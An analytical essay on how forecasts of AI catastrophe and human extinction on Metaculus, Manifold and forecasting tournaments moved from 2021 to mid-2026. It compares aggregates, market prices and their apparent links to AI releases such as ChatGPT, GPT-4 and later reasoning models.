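From June to October 2022, the Forecasting Research Institute, an organisation that studies forecasting methods, ran a tournament in which experts and experienced forecasters estimated risks to humanity. For comparison, its write-up gives Metaculus forecasts of 3.99% for an AI catastrophe by 2100 and 1.9% for extinction, although the 1.9% is actually an estimate of near-extinction. These figures match the first forum table, so they were more than a year old when the tournament took place. Dating them to October 2022 would make the chance of an AI catastrophe appear to have risen by 30% since June, just before ChatGPT came out, though there is no evidence that it changed.

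While the tournament was still running, Samotsvety, a small forecasting group that recruits people with strong track records, published a much higher estimate. On 9 September 2022, it put the chance of a "misaligned AI takeover" by 2100 at 25% (Samotsvety, 2022). Eleven members gave estimates, which ranged from 3% to 91.5%. Eli Lifland, a co-founder who ran the survey, dropped the highest and lowest and took the geometric mean of the remaining odds.

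A commenter asked why this was about ten times the Metaculus estimate of 2 to 2.5%. Some of the gap comes from comparing different things. People can lose control to AI systems without dying, so a takeover might not meet the Ragnarök definition of a catastrophe, let alone near-extinction. The Samotsvety question also assumed that no other catastrophe would come first. The community predictions from early 2021 imply a 5.3% chance of an AI catastrophe, which reduces the gap to about fivefold.

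Lifland's explanation was mainly about effort. Metaculus rewards people for making shallow forecasts on many questions, and Lifland guessed that fewer than 20% of its AI forecasters had done work equivalent to reading *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, a long report by the philosopher Joe Carlsmith. Most Samotsvety members had at least read it, and the group had discussed it section by section over several weekly meetings. This extra study doesn't necessarily make their forecasts more accurate, because their main reading was one report arguing that the risk is serious. The meetings also made the members' estimates less independent.

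Others in the comment thread argued that Samotsvety's members were better forecasters. One pointed out that Lifland alone was about as accurate as the whole Metaculus community, so a group of similar people should beat it comfortably. That may be true of questions that resolve within a few years, but skill is a poor explanation for this gap, because when Metaculus gave more weight to its best forecasters, its estimate of AI risk fell. Extremising may account for part of that fall. A superforecaster (someone with an exceptional record in forecasting tournaments) thought Samotsvety came close to an ideal group, but noted that it was less diverse than Metaculus and combined answers more crudely.

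Who joined the group probably mattered more. Samotsvety had found some of its members through social connections, and Lifland acknowledged that this tilted it towards the effective altruism movement, where concern about AI is common. To check for bias, he calculated a separate estimate for the five members who had not been highly engaged in the movement before joining, and got 14%. Ignoring the dropped forecasts, the other six must have averaged about 38%. The five gave "transformative AI" by 2100 an 86% chance, compared with 81% for the whole group, so their disagreement with the others was about how dangerous it would be.

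Even 14% is well above 5.3%, but the differences in definition and study could plausibly explain the remaining gap. All of these estimates were unstable. Lifland personally estimated 35% but could imagine ending up anywhere between 10% and 90% after more thought and discussion. Carlsmith wrote that his central estimate for his own question varied between about 1% and 10%, depending partly on his mood.

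## November 2022 to early 2024: ChatGPT, GPT-4 and the open letters

Between late 2022 and mid-2023, AI became daily news, and the heads of several AI companies warned publicly that it could cause human extinction. Four events stand out:

- 30 November 2022: OpenAI released ChatGPT, a free chatbot.
- 14 March 2023: OpenAI released GPT-4, a much more capable model.
- 22 March 2023: The Future of Life Institute published an open letter asking AI laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months.
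- 30 May 2023: The Center for AI Safety published a one-sentence statement that reducing "the risk of extinction from AI" should be a global priority, alongside risks such as pandemics and nuclear war.

The signatories of the one-sentence statement included the heads of OpenAI (Sam Altman), Google DeepMind (Demis Hassabis) and Anthropic (Dario Amodei), according to *Manifold predicted the AI extinction statement and CAIS*, an account by a Manifold employee.

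### The doubling between June 2022 and September 2023

Tamay's forum table gives the best comparison across these events. Tamay recalculated it on 24 September 2023 and kept the June 2022 numbers underneath. Both versions use Metaculus predictions, so the difference between them does not come from switching to a different aggregate forecast.

| Cause | Catastrophe by 2100, June 2022 | Catastrophe by 2100, September 2023 | Near-extinction by 2100, June 2022 | Near-extinction by 2100, September 2023 |
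|---|---|---|---|---|
| Artificial intelligence | 3.06% | 6.16% | 1.56% | 3.39% |
| Nuclear war | 1.87% | 2.86% | 0.06% | 0.06% |
| Biotechnology or engineered pathogens | 2.21% | 1.52% | 0.07% | 0.07% |
| Other risks | 1.36% | 1.52% | 0.11% | 0.13% |
| Natural pandemics | 0.51% | 0.62% | Not given | Not given |
| Climate change or geoengineering | 0.51% | 0.00% | 0.01% | 0.00% |
| Nanotechnology | 0.17% | 0.02% | 0.06% | 0.01% |
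| Sum of the rows | 9.69% | 12.70% | 1.87% | 3.66% |

The original table does not include the sums. Tamay's text gives totals of about 17% for catastrophe and 1.9% for near-extinction, but the 1.9% matches the June 2022 column, so Tamay probably forgot to update it. It is smaller than the newer table's figure for near-extinction from AI alone.

Both AI figures slightly more than doubled between June 2022 and September 2023. Dividing the near-extinction figure by the catastrophe figure gives the implied chance that an AI catastrophe would lead to near-extinction, which rose from 51% to 55%. If that chance had stayed at 51%, the near-extinction figure would still have reached 3.14%. Nearly all of its increase therefore came from forecasters thinking an AI catastrophe more likely, rather than deadlier.

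The table doesn't show how much of the rise came from the all-cause answer and how much from the AI share. The AI share alone could have doubled, or both answers could have risen by about 42%.

### Comparing AI with the other risks

AI accounts for the whole net increase, since the other risks together went from 6.63% to 6.54%. Greater pessimism about the century can't explain the changes on its own. The all-cause answer is used to calculate every row, so if only that answer had risen, every risk would have grown in the same proportion. Instead, the estimate for nuclear war rose by about half and the estimate for biotechnology fell by nearly a third.

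The AI forecast grew faster than each forecast we compared it with, but how much of its doubling was specific to AI depends on the comparison. If it had grown only as fast as the forecast for nuclear war, it would have reached 4.68%, and the actual figure is 1.3 times that. The same calculation gives 2.0 times for all the other risks combined and 2.9 times for biotechnology.

These comparisons are also weaker than a control group in an experiment, because worry about AI can affect the other rows. Suppose forecasters put the chance of a global catastrophe at 20% and give AI and nuclear war a 25% share each, so the risk from each is 5%. If they then raise the AI risk to 10%, to be consistent they should raise the all-cause forecast to 25%, raise the AI share to 40% and cut the nuclear share to 20%, which keeps the nuclear risk at 5%. But if they leave the nuclear share at 25%, the nuclear risk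 appears to rise to 6.25%.

Some of the increase for nuclear war could have come about this way, but it could also reflect the war in Ukraine, since Vladimir Putin renewed his nuclear threats in September 2022. If worry about AI did raise the nuclear forecasts, using them as the baseline understates how much the AI forecasts moved. The fall in the biotechnology forecasts is harder to explain. Forecasters may have started to count a pandemic that an AI system helped to design as an AI catastrophe, but there is no direct evidence of this.

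The formula behind the Metaculus prediction probably exaggerated the changes too. The climate row fell to 0.00%, although an undated list of community predictions gives climate change a 6% share of catastrophes, which shows how strongly the formula could push down low answers. Extremising also magnifies changes in answers below 50%. Raising the odds to the power of 1.5, the rough guide used earlier, turns a rise from 30% to 40% (an increase of a third) into a rise from 22% to 35% (an increase of about 60%). By the same rule, a doubling in the table could correspond to an increase of only about 60% in the product before the adjustment.

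The community predictions, which Metaculus did not extremise, suggest that the rise was real. The chance of a global catastrophe rose from 24% in May 2021 to 36% on 4 March 2024. AI's share of that risk was 22% in early 2021 and 34% in the undated list, which is probably later because it includes causes missing from the first forum table. Multiplying the chance of a catastrophe by AI's share gives a 5.3% chance of an AI catastrophe for the earlier figures and 12% for the later ones. This is a larger increase than in Tamay's table, but it covers a longer period and one of the dates is uncertain.

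### A low starting point

The June 2022 forecast was an unusually low starting point for comparison. *A Global Catastrophe This Century*, an undated Metaculus essay by Tamay, also used Metaculus predictions and put the chance of near-extinction from AI at 2.6%. The essay seems to date from late 2021 or soon after, because it draws on three years of forecasts from a series that began in October 2018. Its count of about 2,700 predictions fits that date, since the series had nearly 2,000 in early 2021 and more than 3,000 in June 2022.

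The known estimates of near-extinction from AI therefore run as follows:

| Date | Near-extinction from AI by 2100 (Metaculus prediction) | Rise from this date to September 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| February 2021 | 1.88% | 80% |
| Probably late 2021 or early 2022 | 2.6% | 30% |
| June 2022 | 1.56% | 117% |
| September 2023 | 3.39% | – |

The estimate rose by 30% from the essay's figure, which hardly needs explaining. Before doubling, it had fallen by 40%, probably within a year, and no AI news obviously explains the fall. Part of the doubling could be a recovery from this dip. But recovery can't be the whole explanation, because 3.39% is the highest of the four figures and the chance of an AI catastrophe was also 54% higher than in early 2021.

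People were also forecasting more. Tamay counted about 5,000 predictions on these questions in September 2023, roughly 2,000 of them added in the previous 15 months, compared with about 1,000 in the 16 months before that. The count includes updates, so it doesn't show how many came from newcomers. Tamay had already warned that people most concerned about catastrophic risks may be more likely to enter forecasts and keep them current. If so, a rise in forecasting could by itself raise the estimate.

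### Which event was it?

The two versions of the table are 15 months apart, and all four events fall between them. The forecast for near-extinction from AI could have moved in many ways during that time. It could have climbed back to 2.6% in the summer of 2022, before ChatGPT came out, and then risen by another 30% to reach 3.39%. It could equally have stayed at 1.56% until March 2023, jumped to 5% after GPT-4 and the pause letter, and drifted down to 3.39% by September. In either case, ChatGPT would have little to do with the rise.

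A reading from February 2023 would help to separate the effect of ChatGPT from that of GPT-4, and one from early May would separate the effect of the extinction statement from that of everything before it. The effects of GPT-4 and the pause letter would be hard to separate even with daily readings, because the two came only eight days apart and forecasters take time to respond. The 2,000 new predictions average about 130 a month across some 14 questions, or roughly nine per question. At that pace, the 20 or so forecasts needed to move the AI share substantially would have taken two months to come in after GPT-4 or the pause letter, and by then the extinction statement was nearly out. But forecasts probably came in faster after big news, and the AI questions are more popular than the others, so the real delay may have been a few weeks.

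Some forecasters also knew what was coming, so a forecast from the week before an announcement may already be influenced by it. According to *How well did Manifold predict GPT-4?*, a Manifold market on GPT-4's release date jumped after an executive at Microsoft Germany said on 9 March 2023 that the release was imminent. Traders had been betting heavily on an early release throughout February, and some claimed to have inside information. Manifold traders also anticipated the extinction statement.

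The best estimates from shortly before ChatGPT come from a different group of forecasters, in a Forecasting Research Institute tournament that stopped accepting updates on 31 October 2022. The median of 88 superforecasters was a 2.13% chance that AI would kill more than 10% of humanity within a five-year period by 2100, and the median of 30 AI experts was 12%. Metaculus's prediction for nearly the same outcome was about 1.4 times the superforecasters' median in June 2022 and 2.9 times that median by September 2023. The superforecasters' estimate was almost a year old by then, and they might have raised it too.

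The Institute surveyed its forecasters again between November 2022 and February 2023, around the time ChatGPT came out, but asked different questions. Superforecasters gave a 1% chance of human extinction by 2100 if artificial general intelligence arrives by 2070. During the tournament, the same people had given 0.225% for extinction from AI without that condition. Adding the condition would be expected to raise the estimate, so we can't tell from the survey whether ChatGPT had changed anyone's mind.

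A reader of the tournament results asked for an update that took ChatGPT and GPT-4 into account, and said they knew many people who had recently raised their estimates of doom or come to expect advanced AI sooner. This is only an anecdote, but it suggests that at least some individuals revised their views, apart from any effect newcomers had on the averages.

### What the other questions showed

The other readings from 2023 and early 2024 don't fill the gap, because they all come from after the extinction statement:

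| Date | Question | Source of the number | Reading |
|---|---|---|---|
| About June 2023 | AI wipes out humanity before 2030 | Manifold price | 25% |
| Probably second half of 2023 | Human extinction before 2030, any cause | Manifold price | 14% |
| Probably second half of 2023 | Human extinction by 2100, any cause | Metaculus community prediction | 1.4% |
| Probably second half of 2023 | Lethality of an AI catastrophe | Metaculus community prediction | 75% |
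| Probably second half of 2023 | Extinction if the population falls by 95% | Metaculus community prediction | 40% |
| 4 March 2024 | Global catastrophe by 2100, any cause | Metaculus community prediction | 36% |
| 4 March 2024 | Human extinction by 2100, any cause | Metaculus community prediction | 2% |

The four readings from the second half of 2023 come from the Manifold comment, mentioned earlier, that multiplied several Metaculus forecasts. The commenter cites the results of the 2022 tournament, which appeared in July 2023 according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk*. Someone who replied referred to the "next seven years" before 2030, which suggests the comment dates from 2023 rather than 2024.

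#### Lethality

The community prediction rose from 51% in early 2021 to 75%, which complicates the finding that lethality barely changed. The figure implied by the Metaculus predictions rose only from 47% to 55% between February 2021 and September 2023.

Extremising can't explain the large gap between the two aggregates, because with a power of 1.5 it would turn 75% into 84%, not 55%. More likely, people with strong track records were less convinced that an AI catastrophe would kill nearly everyone. People who had forecast recently dominated the community prediction in 2023 and were probably more pessimistic, though they may not have been new to the question.

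The overall rise looks much bigger in the community's numbers than in the Metaculus prediction, which rose by 80% from early 2021 to September 2023. Multiplying the community's 36% chance of a global catastrophe, 34% AI share and 75% lethality gives a 9% chance of near-extinction from AI, more than three times the 2.7% of early 2021. This figure is rough because the three answers come from different dates, one of them unknown. The crowd as a whole seems to have raised its estimate by a larger factor than its most accurate members did.

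#### Extinction from any cause

The median forecast on the oldest extinction question moved in the same direction, but less clearly. It was 1% in 2019 and early 2021, 1.4% in late 2023 and 2% in March 2024. Because of rounding, the last relative increase could be anywhere from about 7% to almost 80%.

A forum post comparing extinction forecasts gives a much lower figure for this question, 0.3%, and a comment on the post gives 0.5%. Both figures almost certainly date from after 2023, so they are not good evidence that the crowd became less worried that year, following ChatGPT's release. The post's 3.66% chance of near-extinction from all causes, based on Metaculus predictions, is exactly the sum of the September 2023 column in Tamay's table. The post also discusses a survey of AI researchers whose results came out in January 2024, so it dates from 2024 at the earliest. Since the question stood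 at 2% in March 2024, the 0.3% is probably from later than that.

The post was probably not written much after mid-2025. Its community figure for near-extinction is 12.16%, which would be hard to reach once the forecast lethality of an AI catastrophe had fallen to 22%, as it had in a copy with headlines from August 2025. The low extinction forecasts are therefore part of the decline after early 2024.

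Whether the extinction question contradicted the Ragnarök questions depends on which aggregate is used. In late 2023, forecasters gave a 40% chance that humanity would die out if its population fell by 95%. Multiplying the 12.16% aggregate by 40% gives a 4.9% chance of extinction, well above the 1.4% or 2% that people entered directly. Multiplying the 3.66% aggregate by 40% gives 1.5%, which is consistent with the direct forecasts. The agreement may be a coincidence, since the 40% is itself a community prediction.

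Another Metaculus question conflicts with the rest however the forecasts are aggregated. It asks how the existential risk from artificial general intelligence (AGI) depends on when AGI arrives, and forecasters gave answers from 9.3% to 50% for different periods. The list of forecasts from 4 March 2024 uses a calculation in a comment on this question to get a 48% chance that AGI arrives by 2100 and kills more than 95% of humans. Yet the same list gives only a 36% chance that the population falls by at least 10% in any five-year period. People who seek out this question are presumably more worried about AGI than average, and the calculation may be older than the list.

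#### Manifold

Manifold's probabilities were far higher than anything on Metaculus. Around June 2023, its market on AI wiping out humanity before 2030 stood at 25%, about 18 times the Metaculus community's figure for extinction from any cause over the whole century. In the tournament that closed the previous October, AI experts had given 0.02% for extinction from AI by 2030, and superforecasters 0.0001%, even though their question also counted as extinction outcomes that left a few thousand people alive.

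Later in the year, the market on extinction from any cause was at 14%, which is inconsistent with a 25% chance of extinction from AI alone. Even if both prices held at the same time, a trader betting against the gap would have earned less than 2% a year, so the gap could persist.

The employee who wrote *Manifold predicted the AI extinction statement and CAIS* thought the 25% represented Manifold users' beliefs reasonably well, because people were buying on both sides and no very large standing orders were holding the price there. Manifold's users may well have been much more worried than Metaculus's, but the gap between the two sites is too large to treat Manifold's price as a considered forecast.

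One price per market isn't enough to tell whether prices rose after ChatGPT or GPT-4. The employee described the AI market as "fairly stable at 25%" shortly after the extinction statement came out. This is weak evidence that the statement didn't cause a large jump in that market, although the employee didn't say how long the price had been stable.

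## 2024 to 2026: reasoning models and agents

OpenAI released o1, the first widely available reasoning model, in September 2024. Reasoning models work through a problem in many intermediate steps before they answer, which made them much better than earlier chatbots at mathematics and programming. In 2025 and 2026, AI companies released increasingly capable agents, which are systems that carry out long tasks, such as writing and testing a program, with little supervision.

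The chance of near-extinction from AI implied by the Metaculus community predictions fell from 7.5% in October 2024 to 2.6% in the latest readings. Most of the fall happened in about six months of 2025, and the figure has risen slightly since its low that summer.

### The readings in order

The table gives the known community predictions in their most likely order, with the number of forecasters in brackets where the page shows it.

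| Date of reading | AI share | Lethality | Global catastrophe, any cause | AI releases at about that time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mid-September 2024 | 35% (368) | 65% | – | OpenAI's o1 |
| October 2024 | 37% | 68% (226) | 30% (347) | – |
| Winter 2024–25 | 36.9% (380) | 45% (241) | – | DeepSeek's reasoning model R1 and OpenAI's agent Operator (both January) |
| Probably February 2025 | 40% | 50% | 33% | Anthropic's coding agent Claude Code |
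| Probably early 2025 | 30% (384) | – | – | – |
| Probably mid-2025 | 27% (410) | 20% | – | OpenAI's ChatGPT agent (July) |
| August 2025 | – | 22% | 35% (398) | – |
| Mid-October 2025 | 28% (432) | 25% (299) | 33% (413) | – |
| Late October 2025 | 27% (433) | 30% (304) | 35% (413) | – |
| June 2026 | 25% (468) | 30% (329) | – | – |

The autumn 2024 readings are easier to date than the others. The copy of Metaculus' AI share question that lists 368 forecasters shows headlines from 12 and 13 September 2024, including one about a scientist's warning that o1 was "particularly dangerous". The October 2024 copy of Metaculus' lethality question shows all three forecasts on one page, which no later copy does. The count of 347 for that autumn comes from Tamay's all-cause question.

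The February 2025 row comes from a post on the forum LessWrong that reviewed AI disaster questions on Metaculus and Manifold. The post was probably written after 6 February 2025, because it describes a rule about human involvement that the creator of one Manifold market did not clarify until that day. It reports that the middle half of forecasts on the AI share ran from 15% to 75%, the same range as in the copy of Metaculus' page with 380 forecasters. The two readings were therefore probably taken close together, and the reading with 384 forecasters probably came soon afterwards. If so, the AI share dropped quickly from 40% to 30%, while at most four people joined the question.

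In October 2025, the lethality forecast rose by four or five percentage points within weeks. Metaculus' *Will there be a positive transition to a world with radically smarter-than-human* (2020) listed it at 25%, and a copy of another Metaculus page with the same 299 forecasters listed it at 26%. By the end of the month, Tamay's all-cause page listed it at 30%, with only five more forecasters. It was still 30% when Metaculus' count reached 309, and in Metaculus' June 2026 listing, with 329 forecasters.

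The timing of the releases has no simple relationship to the fall. The AI share rose slightly after o1 and was at its highest known value, 40%, in the weeks after R1 and Operator came out. It then fell during the months when companies were introducing agents. Lethality had already fallen from 68% to about 50% by early 2025, and by August it was less than half of that.

### Multiplying the answers at different dates

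The product rule turns these answers into two series. The first row below repeats the community predictions from early 2021 for comparison.

| Date | Global catastrophe | AI share | Lethality | AI catastrophe by 2100 | Near-extinction from AI by 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Early 2021 | 24% | 22% | 51% | 5.3% | 2.7% |
| October 2024 | 30% | 37% | 68% | 11.1% | 7.5% |
| February 2025 | 33% | 40% | 50% | 13.2% | 6.6% |
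| August 2025 | 35% | 27% | 22% | 9.5% | 2.1% |
| Late October 2025 | 35% | 27% | 30% | 9.5% | 2.8% |
| Latest | 35% | 25% | 30% | 8.8% | 2.6% |

Between October 2024 and February 2025, the implied chance of an AI catastrophe rose, but the chance of near-extinction fell slightly because forecasters came to expect such a catastrophe to be less deadly. Both had fallen sharply by August.

The latest forecast for near-extinction is almost the same as in early 2021, before ChatGPT. Forecasters now put the chance of an AI catastrophe about two thirds higher than they did then, but they think it much less likely that a catastrophe would kill nearly everyone if one happens.

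Tamay's September 2023 figures of 6.16% and 3.39% don't belong in this series because they are Metaculus predictions. The community figure for near-extinction was roughly 9% from 2023 to early 2024, which suggests that the decline had begun by autumn 2024.

In the last row, the AI share and the lethality are from June 2026, but the newest all-cause reading, also 35%, is from a copy of jzima's extinction question stored by November 2025. That answer may have risen since then. Metaculus' June 2026 listing has a topic for the war in Iran, and if the war made forecasters more worried about nuclear weapons, they might have lowered the AI share and raised the all-cause answer without changing their view of AI. The row's product would then be too low. An all-cause answer of 40% would give 10% for catastrophe and 3% for near-extinction. The catastrophe figure would reach its February 2025 level of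 13.2% only if the all-cause answer were 53%, far above any known reading.

### How much came from each answer

The implied chance of an AI catastrophe has fallen since February 2025 only because the AI share fell; the all-cause answer rose slightly. Lower AI share and lower lethality contributed about equally to the fall in the near-extinction estimate. The drop in AI share from 40% to 25% would alone have lowered that estimate from 6.6% to 4.1%, and the drop in lethality from 50% to 30% would alone have lowered it to 4.0%.

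The split is different if the comparison starts in October 2024. The change in the AI share alone would have lowered the estimate from 7.5% to 5.1%, and the change in lethality alone would have lowered it to 3.3%. Proportionally, lethality accounts for about twice as much of the fall as the AI share. So over the whole period, forecasters mainly changed their minds about how deadly an AI catastrophe would be, but that isn't true of the part after February 2025.

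The lethality forecast is also the less stable of the two. In February 2025 the middle half of its forecasts ran from 15% to 87.5%, so many people were near one end of the scale or the other and few were near the middle. With so few in the middle, the median can move a long way when a small share of the weight shifts from one side to the other, and newcomers may have caused such a shift. The mean would be steadier, but the only known one is 60%, from October 2024, when the median was 68%.

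In the copy of Metaculus' page with 380 forecasters, a quarter of the crowd put the AI share at 75% or higher. In the copy with 410 forecasters, the top quarter started at 54%. The bottom quarter barely changed, ending at 15% in the first copy and 13% in the second. Most of the change therefore came from people who had thought AI the most likely cause of a global catastrophe, either because they lowered their forecasts or because fewer of them had forecast recently.

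### Forecasts that stayed put

The all-cause forecast stayed between 30% and 36% from March 2024 to late 2025, so general optimism about the century can't explain the fall. The range covering the middle half of forecasts widened from 14–52% in February 2025 to 10–60% in the August copy of Tamay's question.

Forecasters also did not become more hopeful about surviving disasters in general. In October 2024 they gave a 22% chance that a catastrophe from some "other risk", outside the named causes, would kill nearly everyone. In August 2025 they put this at 23.9%, while the figure for AI had fallen to 22%. A year earlier, the AI figure had been three times as high as the one for other risks. The figure for a biological catastrophe went from 8% to 7%. The "other risk" question had only 34 forecasters, but AI is the only cause for which the known forecasts show a large change.

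The all-cause forecast stayed stable while the estimated risk from AI fell, which is puzzling. In February 2025 the crowd's answers implied a catastrophe risk of about 20 percentage points from everything except AI (33% minus 13.2%). The latest answers imply about 26 points. A consistent forecaster would have had to become about six points more worried about wars, pandemics and other dangers, and about four points less worried about AI. A simpler explanation is that many of those who lowered their AI share never updated their all-cause forecast, or never made one, though some people may have changed their views in this way.

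Forecasters also didn't move the date of a possible catastrophe further into the future. Another Metaculus question asks when an AI catastrophe will happen if one happens this century. According to the LessWrong post, by early 2025 the median had been between 2035 and 2037 for more than a year, and in October 2025 it was April 2036. The post suggests that this stability partly reflected a lack of new forecasts.

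In October 2025, the 451 people who had answered the question about a positive transition to a world with much smarter AI put the probability of one at 50%, so lower forecasts of lethality don't imply that forecasters expect AI to go well. Some outcomes that fall short of a "positive transition" would not be disasters, but others could be disasters without killing 95% of humanity.

### Direct questions about extinction

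The questions that ask about extinction directly, or about something close to it, don't show the same fall.

In a copy stored by January 2025, lbiii's question on whether AI will reduce humanity below 5,000 people was at 1%, with 44 forecasters. It was at 2% in the LessWrong post and still at 2% in October 2025, when it had 76 forecasters. The rise may be mostly rounding. But a fall as large as the Ragnarök series' 60% drop after February 2025 would have been visible despite rounding, because a displayed 2% is at most 2.5%, and a 60% drop from there would leave 1%.

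This brought the two sets of questions closer together. In February 2025 the Ragnarök product for near-extinction was more than three times the forecast for the population falling below 5,000, and now it is about 1.3 times that forecast. The answers are no more consistent, however. Taken literally, the new figures imply that if AI killed 95% of humanity, the population would have about a three in four chance of continuing down to 5,000. Yet forecasters elsewhere on the site give only a 22% chance of extinction within 20 years of a fall below 400 million. The 5,000-people question has a looser test of what AI caused, which may explain some of the mismatch. The small group that answers it is probably also more worried than average.

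The forecast for extinction within five years of AGI was 1%, with 70 forecasters, in a copy of will_aldred's question apparently from late 2024. It was 7% in February 2025 and 2% in October, with 142 forecasters on will_aldred's page. The last two known readings look like a smaller version of the Ragnarök fall, but over the whole period the forecast rose slightly if it changed at all.

Such jumps happen easily on these questions because opinion is so divided. The late 2024 copy shows a median of 1% and a mean of 13.2%. If half the crowd was at 1% or below, the other half must have averaged at least 25%. For the 5,000-people question, where the mean was 19.1%, the upper half must have averaged at least 37%. There may be few forecasts between 1% and 10%, so a handful of worried people can move the published number from 1% to 10%.

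The forecast on the old question about extinction from any cause went from 2% in March 2024 to 1% in October 2025, when jzima's page had about 1,800 forecasters. Both figures are rounded, so the actual change could be anything from almost nothing to a fall of four fifths, which makes it weak evidence of a trend. Metaculus lets users vote on the factors behind a forecast, and by November 2025 the top factor for this question was a hostile AI smarter than humans, with 26 votes.

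The highest Metaculus figures still come from the question that links existential risk to when AGI arrives. In February 2025 the crowd gave a 50% risk if AGI came between 2025 and 2030, 29% for the 2030s, 12% for 2040 to 2060, and 8% for the rest of the century. In the June 2026 listing, the median arrival date is February 2033, with a quarter of the probability before 20 March 2029 and a quarter after June 2041. Combining these risks with the arrival dates gives an existential risk of at least 23%, nearly nine times the near-extinction figure from the Ragnarök questions. Existential risk can include outcomes that most people survive, such as a permanent loss of control to AI, but much of the gap probably comes from the unusually worried people who answer this question.

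### Manifold's extinction markets

Manifold's long-term price did not fall either. According to the LessWrong post, in early 2025 traders put the chance of AI wiping out humanity at 12% to 13% in each of four markets, with deadlines in 2060, 2080, 2100 and 2150. In June 2026 Dillard's market for 2100, which had 814 traders, was at 14%. This is probably the 2100 market cited in the post, though the post doesn't include the creator's name. Manifold's figure was about twice the Metaculus product for near-extinction in early 2025 and more than five times as high by June 2026, although extinction is the stricter outcome.

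This is weak evidence that Manifold's users kept their opinions. At a price of 14%, someone who buys No pays 86 mana and collects 100 in 2100, a return of about 0.2% a year. A trader who had become much less worried would therefore earn almost nothing by pushing the price down. According to the post, the nearly equal prices for 2060 to 2150 suggest that traders expect an AI disaster early or not at all. The prices could equally be similar because nobody finds it worthwhile to correct any of these markets.

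No pays better in markets with an early deadline, and the price in those markets does seem to have fallen. In about June 2023, Manifold traders gave a 25% chance that AI would wipe out humanity before 2030. In early 2025, Randall's market on the same outcome was at 5% and Yudkowsky's was at 13%. If the 25% came from Randall's market, the price fell by four fifths in under two years. The shorter time to the deadline explains little of that drop, because at a constant yearly risk the price would have fallen only to about 20%. Traders may have become less worried, or more of them may have noticed that No is the only side that can pay. This decline was complete by early 2025, before most of the decline on Metaculus.

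Traders also gave much higher odds when they assumed rapid progress. A market on extinction if artificial superintelligence arrives by 2030 was at 32% in the same survey. Like Yudkowsky's market, it resolves early, so it partly measures how traders expect opinion to change.

### Markets on smaller disasters

If an AI disaster killed thousands of people, Manifold would still be running and traders could collect on Yes. The user scrooge mcduck created a series of markets on such disasters for that reason, and expected AI disasters to follow a power law, in which each tenfold increase in deaths makes a disaster less likely by a constant factor. The alternative view is that AI will cause a few minor accidents and then suddenly kill everyone, with little in between.

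In April 2025, Manifold's *Does an AI disaster kill at least 10,000,000 people before 2040?* listed these prices:

| Deaths from one AI disaster before 2040 | Price |
|---|---|
| At least 100 | 78% |
| At least 1,000 | 60% |
| At least 10,000 | 36% |
| At least 100,000 | 29% |
| At least 1 million | 25% |
| At least 10 million | 18% |
| At least 100 million | 16% |
| At least 1 billion | 7% |

On average, each tenfold increase in deaths cuts the probability by about 30%. The curve is flatter in the middle than at the ends, since a disaster with 100 million deaths is almost half as likely as one with 10,000. This fits neither view well, but the prices are too rough to settle the argument. The market for 10 million deaths had only nine traders. In scrooge mcduck's parallel series, which ends in 2029, the price for at least 10,000 deaths had recently been 56%. The price for 2040 was 36%, though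 it should have been at least as high, because any disaster before 2029 is also one before 2040.

A billion deaths is about 12% of humanity, so the 7% in the last row is Manifold's closest equivalent to a forecast of AI catastrophe in the Ragnarök sense. Metaculus' forecast at about the same time was 13.2%, but it covered 60 more years. The two sites' forecasts differed far less for disasters of this size than for extinction.

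Manifold's *Will AI cause an incident resulting in $1b of losses* is the only market on smaller disasters with known prices from two dates. It covers a single event directly caused by AI decisions or actions, with each death counted as $10 million of damage.

| Incident happens by the end of | April 2025 (70 traders) | October 2025 (71 traders) |
|---|---|---|
| 2025 | 15% | 8% |
| 2026 | 34% | 25% |
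| 2027 | 45% | 45% |
| 2028 | 53% | 54% |
| 2029 | 55% | 62% |
| 2030 | 71% | 71% |

The prices for the earlier years fell because half a year had passed without an incident. If traders' expectations had otherwise stayed the same, the prices for 2027 and 2029 should also have fallen, to about 38% and 50%. But in the October copy of Manifold's page, the 2027 price was unchanged and the 2029 price had risen. Traders had become slightly more worried about accidents while the Metaculus forecasts for catastrophes were dropping. However, the market gained only one trader in that time, so one or two people could have caused the change.

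In early 2025, Metaculus forecasters also gave an 80% chance that an AI malfunction would kill at least 100 people or do at least $1 billion of damage before 2032, and a 25% chance that one would reach the next threshold of 1,000 deaths or $200 billion. These questions exclude disasters that a person ordered or that happened because people failed to monitor the system properly. Manifold's market on whether AI would cause a million deaths or $100 billion in damage before 2030, which includes deliberate misuse, was at 32%.

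Other markets had even fewer traders. By March 2025, seven people had traded in Manifold's market on AI killing more than 5% of humans before 2030, and the price was 5%. Manifold's *Will AI be blamed for ≥1,000 deaths by end of 2035?* had six traders and a price of 73% in February 2026. Its creator had ruled that the deaths could add up over years of crashes by self-driving cars, so this price isn't comparable with the 60% for a single disaster in the table above.

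### After June 2026

The newest known Metaculus and Manifold readings are from June 2026, before public attention surged in September. That month, Anthropic researchers warned that AI might kill everyone within a decade, according to *Here's how AI could kill us all* (Scribner, 2026).

The closest substitute is a set of expert forecasts in the Forecasting Research Institute's *Automating Catastrophic Risk Forecasts* (September 2026), which put the chance of a catastrophe involving AI at 0.3% by 2030 and 2% by 2050. In October 2025, Metaculus forecasters thought that if an AI catastrophe happens this century, there is a 25% chance that it comes before mid-September 2029 and a 75% chance that it comes before December 2051. Multiplying these by the latest 8.8% forecast for such a catastrophe gives about 2.2% by late 2029 and 6.6% by the end of 2051. Even after its fall, the Metaculus forecast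 was therefore about seven times the experts' figure for the near date and three times for the later one, provided both groups mean roughly the same thing by a catastrophe.

The Institute published these figures when it launched a dashboard on which several language models forecast catastrophic risks, with updates in close to real time. These updates would fill the months-long gaps that make the human record hard to interpret. Turnover would still be a problem, because replacing an old model with a newer one could also change the forecasts.

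## Whether the forecasts followed news of AI capabilities

The simplest explanation for why the forecasts moved is that forecasters reacted to what AI could do. When a new model was stronger than they expected, they would expect AGI sooner. That would leave less time to make AGI safe, so they would also raise their estimate of the risk. If this is right, forecasts of AI catastrophe should rise when the expected date of AGI moves earlier and fall when it moves later.

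Metaculus has asked forecasters when AGI will arrive and how its timing affects the risk of catastrophe. The expected dates moved sharply around the time some new models were released, and forecasters consider early AGI more dangerous. However, the catastrophe forecasts tracked the expected dates poorly.

### When forecasters expect AGI

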